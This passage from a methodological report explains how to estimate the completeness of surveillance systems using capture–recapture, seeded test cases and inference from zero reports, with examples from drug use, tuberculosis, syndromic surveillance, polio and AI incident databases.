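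log(expected size) = constant + 3 list terms + 3 pair terms + 1 three-way term

The list terms reflect how much each list covers, and the pair terms reflect how far two lists tend to include the same events. The sum has eight unknowns, but there are only seven counts, so the analyst has to leave out at least one term. By convention this is the three-way term. Leaving it out means assuming that the link between any two lists is equally strong among events on the third list and events missing from it. If x₁₁₀ is the number of events on lists 1 and 2 but not on list 3, and so on, the model with all three pair terms gives

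x₀₀₀ = (x₁₁₁ × x₁₀₀ × x₀₁₀ × x₀₀₁) / (x₁₁₀ × x₁₀₁ × x₀₁₁)

Nobody can test the assumption behind this formula, because it concerns events that are on no list. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, showed how much an estimate can depend on it. They used three English lists of people with problem use of opiates or crack cocaine in 2009–10: people in treatment, people arrested for possession and people on probation. The lists held 192,551 different people. Four models exactly reproduced all seven counts, one for each combination of lists on which a person could appear.

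| Assumption | Estimated number on no list | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| No three-way term | 734,500 | 927,000 |
| Treatment and arrest independent among people not on probation | 211,500 | 404,000 |
| Arrest and probation independent among people not in treatment | 180,600 | 373,200 |
| Treatment and probation independent among people not arrested | 95,400 | 288,000 |

The conventional choice is 927,000, more than three times the published estimate. It would mean that 2.7% of people aged 15 to 64 used heroin or crack, which experts considered infeasible. With a fourth list, of prisoners, the best-fitting of the 113 standard models gave an even higher estimate of 1,614,000.

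Jones and colleagues suspect that referrals distort the estimate. Police and probation services send drug users to treatment, so these people appear on two lists only because one service referred them to another. They are "precaptured", and counting them in the overlap doesn't help estimate how many people are on no list. When two services both refer people to a third, their lists become associated among people on the third list but not among everyone else. The conventional model assumes that this doesn't happen.

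To measure the error, the researchers simulated populations of 200,000. When two lists referred people to a third, the conventional model estimated 173,800. In a second simulation, two pairs of lists were dependent and one list also referred a fifth of its people to another. The conventional model estimated 306,500, and none of the four models that fitted perfectly had an interval containing the true figure. A model that included the referral estimated 199,800, but an analyst would need to know how the services worked to choose it.

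### Tuberculosis in six European countries

In *Completeness of tuberculosis (TB) notification*, Straetemans, Bakker and colleagues (2020) tried the method in six EU countries. They linked each country's notifications to other national registers, mostly of laboratory results and hospital stays, then used log-linear models to estimate how many cases were missing from all of them.

| Country | Notified, of all known cases | Share of known cases | Estimated completeness |
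|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 379 of 384 | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Portugal | 1,997 of 2,328 | 85.8% | 77.0% |
| Finland | 260 of 311 | 83.6% | 76.5% |
| Croatia | 489 of 662 | 73.9% | Implausible result |
| Netherlands | 814 of 998 | 81.6% | Not attempted |
| Slovenia | 118 of 118 | 100% | Not attempted |

The method's clearest result was in Denmark, where it was hardly needed because the registers already held 384 of an estimated 385 tuberculosis cases. In Croatia, the model estimated 1,705 cases beyond the 662 known ones. Most of the known Croatian cases that nobody had notified were only in the hospital register, which may well have included patients who turned out not to have tuberculosis.

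Such false entries can greatly change the estimate, as they did in Finland. The registers initially held 573 supposed cases, and the conventional model estimated more than 15 times as many unseen ones. Because a review of patient files at two Finnish hospitals had found that 90% of the tuberculosis codes were wrong, the researchers removed 90% of the cases known only from hospitals or primary care. The estimate of unseen cases then fell to 29. The Finnish completeness figure therefore depends heavily on how well those two hospitals represent the whole country.

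In Portugal, the matching rule made a large difference to the case count. When the researchers required identical details, errors in the registers prevented many matches, and they counted 3,561 different cases. Accepting likely matches reduced the count to 2,786, and excluding "possible" cases reduced it to 2,328. Together, these changes raised the share notified from 60% to 86% before the researchers estimated the number of unseen cases.

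In the Netherlands and Slovenia, the registers overlapped too much for capture–recapture. Every laboratory-confirmed Dutch case had also reached the notification register, so the laboratory list could not serve as a separate source. In Slovenia, one university hospital provides most of the services the registers depend on. Straetemans and colleagues conclude that routine linking of good registers should make capture–recapture unnecessary in EU countries.

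### The dispute over the method

Tilling (2001), in *Capture-recapture methods*, argued that disease registers should estimate how many cases they miss, because researchers often assume that a carefully run register is complete. For example, an international project on heart attacks and strokes set criteria for treating its centres as equally complete, such as the share of fatal cases outside hospital, but had no evidence that meeting them ensured completeness.

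Coull, Silver and colleagues say in *Direct assessment of completeness of ascertainment in a stroke incidence study* that capture–recapture cannot reliably show how complete a stroke register is, and they tested different ways of finding patients directly. The statistician Richard Cormack called omitting the three-way interaction term an "act of faith".

Defenders of the method accept many of these criticisms and recommend using it more carefully. Van Hest, Grant and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating infectious diseases incidence*, prefer three independent lists and a simple log-linear model. They suggest truncated models, which use only the number of lists each case is on, as a check. If these give a far lower total than a complex log-linear model, the log-linear model has probably failed.

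A recent test suggests that referrals may sometimes matter less than Jones and colleagues feared. Bradley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative analysis of methodological practices used in capture–recapture population size estimation*, estimated how many adults under 65 in New York State had opioid use disorder in 2020. They ran the analysis eight times, with a broad or narrow case definition, with or without referrals from ambulances to hospitals, and with or without overdose deaths. The broad definition counted a person after one overdose, and the narrow one required two unless there was other evidence of the disorder. The estimates ranged from 4.6% to 9.9% of adults. Removing referrals alone did not change the estimate significantly, but changing the case definition usually did.

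Bradley and colleagues still recommend removing referrals, and leaving out deaths because a dead person cannot appear on a later list. They consider an estimate with referrals better than none when removing them is too much work. However, nobody knows the true figure for New York, so the test shows how sensitive the estimates are to each choice but not which is right. Between 78% and 89% of the estimated total were on none of the lists. The researchers also averaged over many models, but Jones and colleagues think this does not solve the problem when every model in the set is wrong.

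Outside evidence can sometimes support the conclusion that a surveillance system is missing cases, even if the estimate of how many is doubtful. In the Italian region of Marche, telephone surveillance found 0.54 cases of sudden limp paralysis a year per 100,000 children. *Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis* put the true rate at 3.84, so by that estimate surveillance found about 14% of cases. Whether or not 3.84 is accurate, the telephone system fell short of WHO's target for such surveillance, which is one case per 100,000.

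### Matching AIID and AIM

The main weakness of pairing AIID with AIM is that both rely on the news, and Mengesha and colleagues think their sources probably overlap substantially. This dependence lowers the estimated total, as in the example with 100 newsworthy events. Duplicates and differences in definition raise it. If each of AIM's events appears twice and the evaluator matches only one copy, the estimate doubles. Some of AIM's hazards could never enter AIID, so they would lengthen AIM's list without adding any matches. These errors might cancel out and produce a plausible total, but an evaluator couldn't tell from the total whether they had.

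An evaluator would therefore start by limiting both lists to actual harm of one kind, in one country and period, and turning entries into individual events. Mengesha and colleagues did much of this when they searched both databases for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2025, AIM returned 77 matches. After the researchers removed duplicates and composite stories, which describe a general pattern rather than a single event, three individual cases remained. AIID returned 12 matches: six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three composites. A language model had attributed 10,000 to 110,000 instances of harm to these 12 entries, nearly all of them to two of the composites.

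Suppose all three of AIM's individual cases are also in AIID. The raw counts would give 12 × 77/3 = 308 events, and the cleaned counts would give 6 × 3/3 = 6. With only one shared case, the cleaned estimate would be 18. Mengesha and colleagues also used OpenAI's published rates and figures on chatbot use to estimate that there were about 4 million such conversations in the year. That estimate involves several rough assumptions, but even if it were a thousand times too high, capture–recapture would have missed almost all of them, because hardly any could have become a news story.

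Matching entries takes judgement too. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents to train and test software that ranks known incidents by how similar in meaning they are to a new report. Using full descriptions as well as titles improved the ranking measures by 15 to 25 percentage points. In one of their examples, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent. The number of workers needing treatment was 54 in one headline, while the number taken to hospital was 24 in another, so a rule that required equal numbers of victims would miss the match. The software could shorten the search, but it ranks a known incident first even when the report describes a new one. Someone would still have to decide whether the two match, and each missed match would raise the estimate.

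Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, merged reports in this way for failures of AI agents, systems that act through software tools. They gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, company disclosures, court records and the press. They linked candidates by identifiers, shared sources, company and date, and similar titles, and a curator reviewed every proposed link. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. The researchers warn that the duplicates cannot be used to estimate how many events were undisclosed or missed, because the sources overlap and are not random samples. Capture–recapture could in principle estimate how many disclosed events they missed, but only with sources that did not feed one another, and it could not count events that nobody disclosed.

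### Less dependent lists

Court filings would add less than an independent source would. AIID already accepts them, and many of the AIM entries on chatbots and self-harm concern lawsuits, so a case can pass from the court to the press and from there to both databases. Regulators' files are probably less dependent on the news, because the law obliges companies to report certain events whether or not the press covers them. Complaints to a consumer agency come from the people affected and can include harms that no newspaper would cover. But a complaint or official report may follow from a news story or lead to one.

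Jones and colleagues advise analysts to choose lists that have no complicated links to each other. If that isn't possible, they advise recording when each case entered each list and who referred it while matching the lists. For AI incidents, the evaluator could check whether an AIID entry cites the regulator's file and remove those matches from the overlap before calculating the estimate.

A random survey is the most promising addition, since it can give every affected person the same chance of inclusion. Suppose a survey of 10,000 people in a country of 6 million adults finds 50 who lost money in the past year to a caller with a cloned voice. Two of them complained to the consumer agency, which holds 1,200 such complaints. Capture–recapture gives

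50 × 1,200/2 = 30,000 victims

With only two matches, the interval runs from roughly 9,000 to 245,000. Scaling up the survey directly also gives 30,000, with an interval of about 22,000 to 40,000, and puts the agency's sensitivity at 3% to 5%. The survey can therefore supply most of this information without the overlap. However, the survey would still miss victims who never realised that the voice was artificial.

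## Testing a system with seeded cases

An evaluator who creates the cases herself knows how many there are, whereas in matching studies and capture–recapture she has to estimate the number. If she plants 50 hepatitis reports in a health department's system and the system registers 45, it has detected 90% of them. The five it missed go in cell C of the two-by-two table.

A seeded test measures only the probability of detecting events like the seeds, under stated conditions, from the point where they enter the system. In the shigellosis example, 9 of every 100 infected people had a sample cultured, and the health department learned of 6. An evaluator could test the step from culture to report by sending laboratories samples with known contents under invented patients' names. That test would not cover the 91 people who had no sample cultured, so the sensitivity of the whole system may be far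 lower than the test result.

| Seeded case | What the evaluator does | What it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind laboratory specimen | Sends a sample with known contents as if from a patient | Laboratory testing and reporting | Whether patients seek care and doctors take samples |
| Unannounced test patient | Sends an actor with symptoms to a hospital | Recognition by staff | Whether patients seek care; usually also reporting |
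| Test call | Has a caller report an invented case | Whether a report reaches someone who can act | Everything before the report |
| Fabricated record | Enters data with known values | Transmission, coding and storage | Whether real records are right at the source |
| Simulated outbreak | Adds invented cases to real past counts | Statistical detection | Whether staff act on an alarm |
| Artificial drug effect | Adds invented side effects to real health records | Statistical analysis | Whether doctors diagnose and record side effects |

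Fabricated records are the simplest kind of seeded case. Buehler and colleagues list them, along with reviews of medical records, as a standard against which to measure data quality. If an evaluator enters a patient born on 29 February and the birth date arrives blank, she has found a fault in the software. Counting blanks in real records could not have shown that the software was the cause.

### Test patients and test calls

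*Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) describes 95 visits by actors posing as patients to emergency departments in New York City. Of 50 hospitals invited, 49 took part. In 42 visits, the actor reported fever, respiratory symptoms and recent travel to the Middle East, which should have made staff think of MERS, a dangerous viral infection. In the other 53, the actor reported fever and a rash after a trip to Europe, which suggested measles, and wore make-up that imitated the rash. At most two employees at each hospital knew about the visit. An evaluator came in separately and timed what happened.

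A hospital passed a drill if staff gave the patient a mask and isolated them. It failed if the patient waited more than 30 minutes without a first assessment. Hospitals passed 74 of the 95 drills (78%), and 19 of the 49 hospitals failed at least once. The median time from entry was 1.5 minutes to a mask and 8.5 minutes to isolation, and the longest times were 47 and 57 minutes. These times exclude patients who never got a mask or were never isolated, so they make the hospitals look somewhat faster than they were.

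Staff passed 71 of the 81 drills in which they asked about travel (88%), but only 3 of the 14 in which they didn't (21%). Asking about travel probably helps, although staff who ask may also be more careful in other ways. Each drill ended after a doctor or other health worker first examined the patient, so the drills did not test whether the hospital would have confirmed the infection or told the health department.

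Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, tested what happens when someone tries to report a case. *Live Operators Crucial Factor for Public Health Department Disease-Reporting Hotlines* (2008) describes their 596 unannounced calls to a nationally representative sample of 74 local health departments. The callers posed as doctors or nurses with an urgent case of infectious disease. They refused to give details to anyone except a trained public health professional and, on reaching one, revealed that the call was a test, so no invented case could enter the records. The department directors had agreed to the tests, and the researchers had asked them not to warn their staff.

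### Simulated outbreaks in real data

Syndromic surveillance is meant to detect unusual rises in symptoms or related behaviour before doctors have made diagnoses. Imitating an epidemic in hospitals would take too many actors, so evaluators test these systems by adding invented cases to past data to simulate an outbreak. Buehler and colleagues recommend doing this whenever possible, because real outbreaks are too few and too varied for a fair comparison of systems. They advise evaluators to run many simulations of different scenarios and to plot how detection changes with the alarm threshold. They also suggest a shared data set on which developers could compare their methods. But they warn that simulations cannot fully imitate the variety and unpredictability of real events, and that few outbreaks are well enough documented to serve as models.

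Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007) followed much of this advice in *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*. They took daily counts from nine emergency departments in the Seattle area and created 310 simulated outbreaks that varied in size (5 to 50 extra patients), length (1 to 32 days) and shape. They added each outbreak to four series of counts, starting on 183 different dates, which gave 226,920 test sets. They then compared six detection methods, each with its threshold set to give one alert per 100 days in the original data.

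The best method, a regression model that allowed for weekdays, seasons and holidays, detected 54% of the outbreaks, and the worst detected 34%. The best method detected 85% of outbreaks where two patients a day were normal, but 28% where 60 were. Where 35 a day were normal, it raised an alert in 84% of tests when 35 extra patients arrived on one day and in 46% when 20 extra patients did.

In *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak*, Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues (2006) got much higher figures because they simulated much larger outbreaks. They modelled the release of 0.01, 0.1 or 1 kilogram of anthrax spores near Norfolk, Virginia, which infected 15,000 to 49,000 people on average. They simulated who would fall ill, see a doctor and have a blood test, and added the resulting visits to real clinic records. They ran 1,000 simulations for each amount. The table gives the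 range across the three amounts.

| | One false alarm every 10 days | One false alarm every 40 days |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks detected | 94–100% | 82–98% |
| Mean time from release to detection | 3.1–3.6 days | 4.3–5.1 days |
| Detected before a blood test revealed the first case | 51–59% | 19–28% |
| Mean time saved compared with blood tests | 1.0–1.1 days | About 8 hours |

Routine blood tests detected every simulated outbreak, after 3.7 to 4.1 days on average. A health department that tolerated only one false alarm every 40 days would therefore gain little from the extra system, even though it detected at least 82% of the outbreaks. Some departments wait a day for a second alarm before acting, which could eliminate even that gain.

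A detection rate means little unless outbreak size and alarm frequency are also reported. *The effectiveness of syndromic surveillance for the early detection of waterborne outbreaks* cites a similar test of a CDC system in which detection rates ranged from 24% to 77%, detection took 3.3 to 6.1 days, and background alerts occurred on 1% to 2% of days.

Jackson and colleagues started with patients who had already come to hospital. Colón-González, Lake and colleagues (2018), in *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems*, started with infections and estimated how many would reach England's surveillance data. For cryptosporidiosis, a diarrhoeal disease that can spread through tap water, their central estimates were that 2.3% of patients would see a family doctor during normal hours. In one large city, 64% of such doctors supplied data, and they would record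 75% of these patients under the right heading. Of 1,000 people with symptoms, the system would receive

1,000 × 0.023 × 0.64 × 0.75 ≈ 11 records

spread over many days. The simulations accordingly showed that the system was unlikely to detect outbreaks of fewer than 1,000 people with symptoms. National flu epidemics always led to detection.

The longer an outbreak lasts, the more likely an alarm is to go off during it by coincidence. If alerts occurred independently at a rate of one per 100 days, the chance of at least one during a 32-day outbreak would be 1 − 0.99³² = 28%, even if the method could not detect the outbreak. Colón-González and colleagues reduced this risk by counting an outbreak as detected only after alarms on three consecutive days. An evaluator can also run the same period without the seeds and compare the results.

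Which detection method performs best can depend on how success is defined. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) compares methods on simulated data, reporting both the share of outbreaks with at least one alarm and the share of outbreak days with an alarm. Among the methods with few false alarms, one English method detected the most outbreaks, typically two or three days before the others, but another raised alarms on a larger share of outbreak days. The share of outbreaks detected is the more useful measure for an early warning system.

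All these experiments tested the statistics but not the people who respond to alarms. Sosin and DeThomasis, in *Evaluation Challenges for Syndromic Surveillance*, noticed the same gap in work presented at a 2003 conference and called for tests of whole systems. The gap matters because staff dismiss most alarms and might have dismissed one set off by a simulated outbreak. In England, only about 0.8% of statistical alarms lead to public health action.

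### Artificial drug effects

Researchers who study drug safety compare how often a health problem occurs in people who take different drugs. They express the result as a ratio, where 1 means no difference and 2 means double the risk. To test whether a study design gives the right answer, they need drugs whose effects they already know.

*Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2018) gives three reasons why real known effects are poor tests. Few such effects are available for any particular pair of drugs. Their exact size is uncertain and varies between populations. And doctors who know that a drug causes bleeding, for example, take steps to prevent it, so the effect in the records differs from the known one.

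Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies*, created artificial effects. They began with negative controls, which are health problems that neither of the drugs being compared causes. One was ingrowing toenails in people taking the blood thinners dabigatran or warfarin, for which the true ratio of the two drugs' risks should be 1. If the records show n cases during treatment with dabigatran, adding n invented cases doubles the risk and makes the true ratio 2. The researchers created ratios of 1.5, 2 and 4 this way. They assigned the invented cases mostly to patients whom a statistical model rated as likely to get ingrowing toenails, to preserve the recorded differences between the two groups of patients.

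They then repeated four published study designs on about 50 negative controls each and on the artificial effects made from those controls. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true ratio 95% of the time. The table shows how often the intervals did, before and after the researchers corrected them.

| Study design | True ratio 1, before → after | True ratio 4, before → after |
|---|---|---|
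| Blood thinners, no adjustment for differences between patients | 47% → 98% | 22% → 98% |
| Blood thinners, with adjustment | 88% → 94% | 84% → 96% |
| Antidepressants, patients with bleeding compared with others | 30% → 96% | 6% → 91% |
| Antidepressants, each patient compared with himself or herself at other times | 60% → 92% | 38% → 94% |

For ingrowing nails, the unadjusted design gave 3.30 when the true ratio was 4, with an interval of 3.01 to 3.62.

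To correct the intervals, the researchers estimated from the controls how far each design tends to miss and how much its errors vary. On a logarithmic scale, they modelled the average estimate as

average estimate = a + b × true effect

An unbiased design has a = 0 and b = 1. For the antidepressant design that compared patients with and without bleeding, a was 0.32 and b was 0.95. Since e^0.32 is 1.38, a drug with no effect would, on average, have appeared to raise the risk by 38%. Seeds can help correct a system's results as well as grade them. The correction shifts the intervals by the average error and widens them to allow for its variation.

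### How many seeds are enough

When a system finds 45 of 50 seeds, the simple 95% interval for its sensitivity is 82% to 98%, but this method is unreliable so close to 100%. The exact interval is roughly 78% to 97%. If the true sensitivity were at the lower limit, the system would have a 2.5% chance of finding 45 or more seeds, and if it were at the upper limit, a 2.5% chance of finding 45 or fewer. So a system that finds 90% of 50 seeds may miss more than one event in five.

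Often the evaluator wants to show that sensitivity for a given kind of event is at least some level s. A system with sensitivity s detects n independent seeds without a miss with probability sⁿ. If this is 5% or less, a perfect score shows, with 95% confidence, that sensitivity is at least s. The number of seeds needed is therefore

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(s)

| Sensitivity to be shown | Seeds needed with no miss | Seeds needed with one miss |
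|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

When s is close to 1, an evaluator needs about 3/(1 − s) seeded cases, all of them detected, to show with 95% confidence that a system's sensitivity is at least s. She has to fix the number of seeds and the permitted misses in advance. If she adds seeds whenever the system misses one, she gives it extra chances to pass and can no longer claim 95% confidence.

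A good system can also fail a small test. A system that detects 95% of events has only a 23% chance (0.95²⁹) of finding all 29 seeds, so an evaluator who expects some misses should plan a larger test that allows for them.

The formula assumes that the seeds are independent. Twenty-nine copies of the same message with different names are closer to one seed than to 29. The New York drills have a milder version of this problem. If the drills were independent, 74 passes in 95 would give an interval of about 69% to 85% for the pass rate. But most hospitals had two drills, and staff at the same hospital share training and habits, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

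Adding more seeded cases cannot make up for poor ones. Jackson and colleagues report a narrow interval of 52% to 56% for their best method, but real outbreaks may not look like the ones they simulated.

### Objections and remedies

Seeds may be easier or harder to detect than real events. Foote and colleagues suspect that the painted rash was unconvincing in some drills, and according to several reports, staff were unsure whether travel to Europe was a risk. Either problem would make hospitals look worse than they are with real measles patients. A textbook case with every symptom would make them look better. Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues (2006), in *Approaches to the evaluation of outbreak detection methods*, conclude that simulation gives precise, repeatable results, but that their relevance to real outbreaks depends on the assumptions behind the data. They recommend combining simulation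 with expert investigation of real alarms. An evaluator can also base seeds on real cases, include faint and incomplete ones, and ask experts to pick the seeds out from a mix of seeded and real cases. If the experts do no better than chance, the seeds are probably realistic enough.

Staff who recognise a test may try harder than usual. Evaluators can reduce this risk by visiting unannounced at irregular times and telling as few people as possible about the test. Afterwards, they can ask staff which cases they suspected. The score on the unsuspected seeds is the better guide to everyday performance. If staff suspected 20% of the seeds, handled all of those correctly and scored 90% overall, their score on the other seeds was (0.90 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 87.5%.

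Seeded cases can also contaminate the surveillance data. A forgotten seed is counted as a real case in the statistics, and a convincing one may send a nurse to an address where nobody is ill. The evaluator should keep a sealed list of seeds, remove them afterwards and check against the list that none remain. It is safer still to stop the test before an official record exists, as RAND's callers did, or to work on a copy of the data. Even in a copy, the early cases of a simulated outbreak can raise the level that the software treats as normal. *Evaluation of the application of sequence data to the identification of outbreaks*, which tested detection methods for a pig virus, describes leaving a four-week gap between the baseline and the test period to prevent this.

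No remedy fully covers harms that nobody thought to seed. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues' study of 17 depression treatments used 52 negative controls and up to 156 artificial effects for each comparison. Its corrected results still disagreed with five randomised trials in which the antidepressant bupropion caused fewer sexual side effects than similar drugs. In one database, loss of libido was 43% more common with bupropion than with sertraline, with an interval of 9% to 89%. This may be because doctors prefer bupropion for patients who already have sexual problems, which the records often omit. Schuemie and colleagues acknowledge that artificial effects reflect hidden differences between patients only if the negative controls already do, and a negative control such as a toenail problem is unlikely to reflect a difference in earlier sexual problems.

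An evaluator can narrow the gap by having people who have not seen the system's categories write the seeded cases. She can also test last year's rules on unexpected cases that appeared this year, or combine seeded cases with audits of randomly chosen real records.

### Seeding AI incident systems

RAND's method would be easiest to apply to the channels through which people report AI incidents. With the consent of AIID's management, an evaluator could submit real incidents missing from the database, so that the test added nothing false, and record how many the editors accepted, how long they took and whether they grouped reports correctly. Some submissions should come from new senders, because a small group of regular contributors supplies most of AIID's material and editors may trust them more. To test a regulator's hotline, callers could pose as company staff and reveal the test once they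 reached an official able to act. A perfect score would show that the channel works for people who use it, but not how many harms people report.

AIM suits a replay of past incidents because it uses software to sort the news. The evaluator would take incidents from a source other than AIM, such as court files or collision reports, and collect any press articles about them. Choosing incidents from AIM itself would guarantee a high score, since the software has already found those. The evaluator would then put the articles back among the other news of the same days and run the whole process, including the news platform's initial selection of stories about AI. A test that started with the final classifier would overlook any stories the platform had failed to pass on.

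The replay should give separate results for incidents with many articles and incidents with few. If the software recognises each article with a probability of 60%, independently of the others, it detects an incident with five articles 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵) and one with a single article 60% of the time. Articles about the same event often share wording, so the software's errors are likely to be related, which makes the 99% figure too high. A language model may also have been trained on articles about a famous incident, so recent incidents, or old ones with changed names and places, make a fairer test.

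A developer can test its harm monitor by running conversations through it that people have already labelled as harmful. These seeds shouldn't include examples that engineers used to build the monitor. To keep the seeds from sounding artificial, the developer could take real, harmless conversations and change only what is needed to make them harmful, which is the idea behind the artificial drug effects. When a fast classifier passes suspicious conversations to a slower one, the developer should score each classifier separately. If the first flags 90% of the seeds and the second confirms 80% of those, the two together detect 72%. The developer could also test its human reviewers by adding seeds to the live queue without telling them which conversations are seeds, but it would need to keep those seeds out of its incident counts and training data.

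Labels have to be more accurate than the claim they support. If three of 299 conversations labelled harmful were actually harmless, a perfect monitor would appear to miss three and fail the test for 99% sensitivity.

The overall score also depends on the mix of examples. Suppose a monitor detects 48 of 50 conversations in which a user openly states an intention to harm someone, and 20 of 50 in which the danger emerges gradually. The combined score is 68%. If only a tenth of harmful conversations in real use are of the open kind, the monitor detects

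0.1 × 96% + 0.9 × 40% = 46%

of them. The seeds supply the 96% and the 40%, but the developer has to learn the real mix from a sample of actual use. Some harms are outside the monitor's reach altogether. A user who follows wrong medical advice and falls ill a week later may leave nothing in the conversation to show it.

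## What the absence of reports can show

When a surveillance system has reported nothing, either nothing happened or the system missed whatever did happen. Which is likelier depends on the detection probability p, which an evaluator can estimate with seeded cases. If the system detects each event with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that N events leave no report is

(1 − p)^N

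N events are compatible with zero reports at the 95% level if this chance is at least 5%.

| Detection probability | Largest number of events compatible with zero reports |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1,496 |
| 2% | 148 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 90% | 1 |

For small p, the limit is about 3/p. An evaluator who knows nothing about p cannot set a limit, so she learns almost nothing from zero reports.

### Predictive value negative

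Authorities often want to know how likely it is that there were no events. Buehler and colleagues call this the predictive value negative (PVN), and define it for outbreaks as the probability that none is occurring when the system gives no signal. If staff investigate every alarm and rule out the false ones, the formula is

PVN = (1 − π)/(1 − π × sensitivity)

where π is the probability, before anyone looks at the reports, that an outbreak is under way.

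When an event is rare, even a system that detects nothing has a high predictive value negative (PVN). If the chance of a bioterrorist attack this month is 1%, such a system has a PVN of 99%. Buehler and colleagues therefore treat an absence of reports as reassuring only if the system has been shown to detect outbreaks of the kind and size in question. They suggest checking it against outbreaks that occur anyway, such as seasonal flu and norovirus, which a working system should detect.

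### How polio surveillance checks itself

It is hard to establish that polio is absent. According to *Another look at silent circulation of poliovirus in small populations*, only about one in 200 infections with wild poliovirus type 1 causes paralysis. Even if health workers found every paralysed child, 597 infections could occur without a single case of paralysis.

Health workers also miss some paralysed children, but the polio programme can detect this. Other conditions, such as Guillain-Barré syndrome, also paralyse children, and a doctor cannot reliably tell the cause by examining the child. The programme therefore asks health workers to report every case of sudden limp paralysis in children under 15, and a laboratory tests the child's stool for poliovirus. A region without polio should still report some cases of paralysis. If it reports none, its surveillance is probably weak.

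The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Global Polio Surveillance Action Plan 2025–2026* (2025) sets the current targets. Each year, a country should find at least one case of non-polio paralysis per 100,000 children under 15 if it is at low risk, two if it is at high risk, and three if the virus is circulating there. For at least 80% of cases, an accredited laboratory should receive two stool samples in good condition, taken at least 24 hours apart and within 14 days of the start of paralysis. At least 80% of reporting sites should also report every week, even if they have seen no cases, which distinguishes a clinic without cases from one that has stopped reporting.

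A low rate is a warning that a system may be missing cases, but meeting the target rate does not prove that sensitivity is high. If the capture–recapture estimate for Marche (3.84 per 100,000) is right, a system there that just met the lowest target would find 26% of cases.

National averages can also hide weak regions. *Progress toward poliomyelitis eradication* reports that 25 of 28 high-risk countries met the targets for paralysis and stool samples nationally in 2024. At least 80% of regions met both targets in only 15 of those countries.

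### Nigeria's missed transmission

Nigeria detected a case of wild polio in July 2014 and then no more for two years. In 2015, WHO removed it from the list of countries where the virus was endemic. Then, in July and August 2016, four children in the north-eastern state of Borno became paralysed. *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas* (Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues, 2017) reports that the closest known relative of the children's viruses had last been detected in Borno in 2013. The virus had probably been spreading undetected for about three years.

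The surveillance indicators had looked excellent. *Profile of polio-compatible cases in Nigeria, 2006–2016* (Hamisu, Shuaib and colleagues, 2018) reports a non-polio paralysis rate of 19.5 per 100,000 for 2016, against a target of 2. Stool samples were adequate in 98% of cases. These rates were already high before the outbreak, and most districts had been exceeding the target at least tenfold.

An armed insurgency had put about half of Borno's settlements out of reach, and no polio work took place in insurgent-held areas. A district's rate can exceed the target even when health workers can't reach some of its children. If they reach 80,000 of a district's 100,000 children and find 16 cases, the rate is 16 per 100,000, eight times the target, although nobody has checked the other 20,000.

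Reviewers also found inconsistent reporting in places that health workers could reach. Borno reported 354 cases of paralysis in 2015 and 614 in 2016, after the search intensified and access improved. If the true number was the same in both years, the system found at most 58% of cases in 2015.

Genetic analysis can later reveal that surveillance missed circulating poliovirus, because the virus mutates at a fairly steady rate. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative counted about 60 "orphan" viruses a year in 2022 and 2023. These had mutated so much that they must have circulated undetected for at least a year and a half.

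### What sewage sampling adds

Infected people excrete poliovirus whether or not they are paralysed, so laboratories also test sewage. Between January and mid-September 2025, Afghanistan and Pakistan reported 28 cases of wild polio but 443 positive sewage samples, according to allAfrica's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee*. The samples show that the virus was present in places that may have had no paralysed children. The number of positive samples is not a count of infections, because the same site can test positive repeatedly.

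Sewage sampling has its own background indicator. Poliovirus is an enterovirus, one of a large group of viruses that infect the gut, and most of the others cause mild illness or none. At least half the samples from each site should contain some enterovirus. If they don't, the site may be badly placed or the samples may be spoiling on the way to the laboratory.

The main limit is coverage. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, on average, only 3% of a Nigerian district's population lived near an active sampling site in 2014–16.

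### Scenario trees

Veterinary authorities face the same problem when they want to show trading partners that their country is free from an animal disease. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) proposed a solution called a scenario tree. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the current reference method.

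The tree follows one infected individual from infection to detection, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the steps, as in the shigellosis example. Nightingale and colleagues built such a tree for polio in Nigeria. In their main branch, an infection causes paralysis (0.5%), someone reports the case (90%), health workers collect adequate samples (98% nationally in 2016) and the laboratory finds the virus (97%):

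0.005 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.43%

The researchers adjusted the second and third figures for each district and month.

The analyst then chooses a design prevalence d, the lowest level of infection that the surveillance is supposed to rule out. This is necessary because no practical survey can rule out a single infected animal. If u is the probability of detecting one infected individual, the chance of at least one detection among n individuals is

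Sensitivity = 1 − (1 − d × u)^n

Two independent sources with sensitivities a and b have a combined sensitivity of 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The analyst then puts this figure into the PVN formula to get the probability that the disease is absent, or at least rarer than d.

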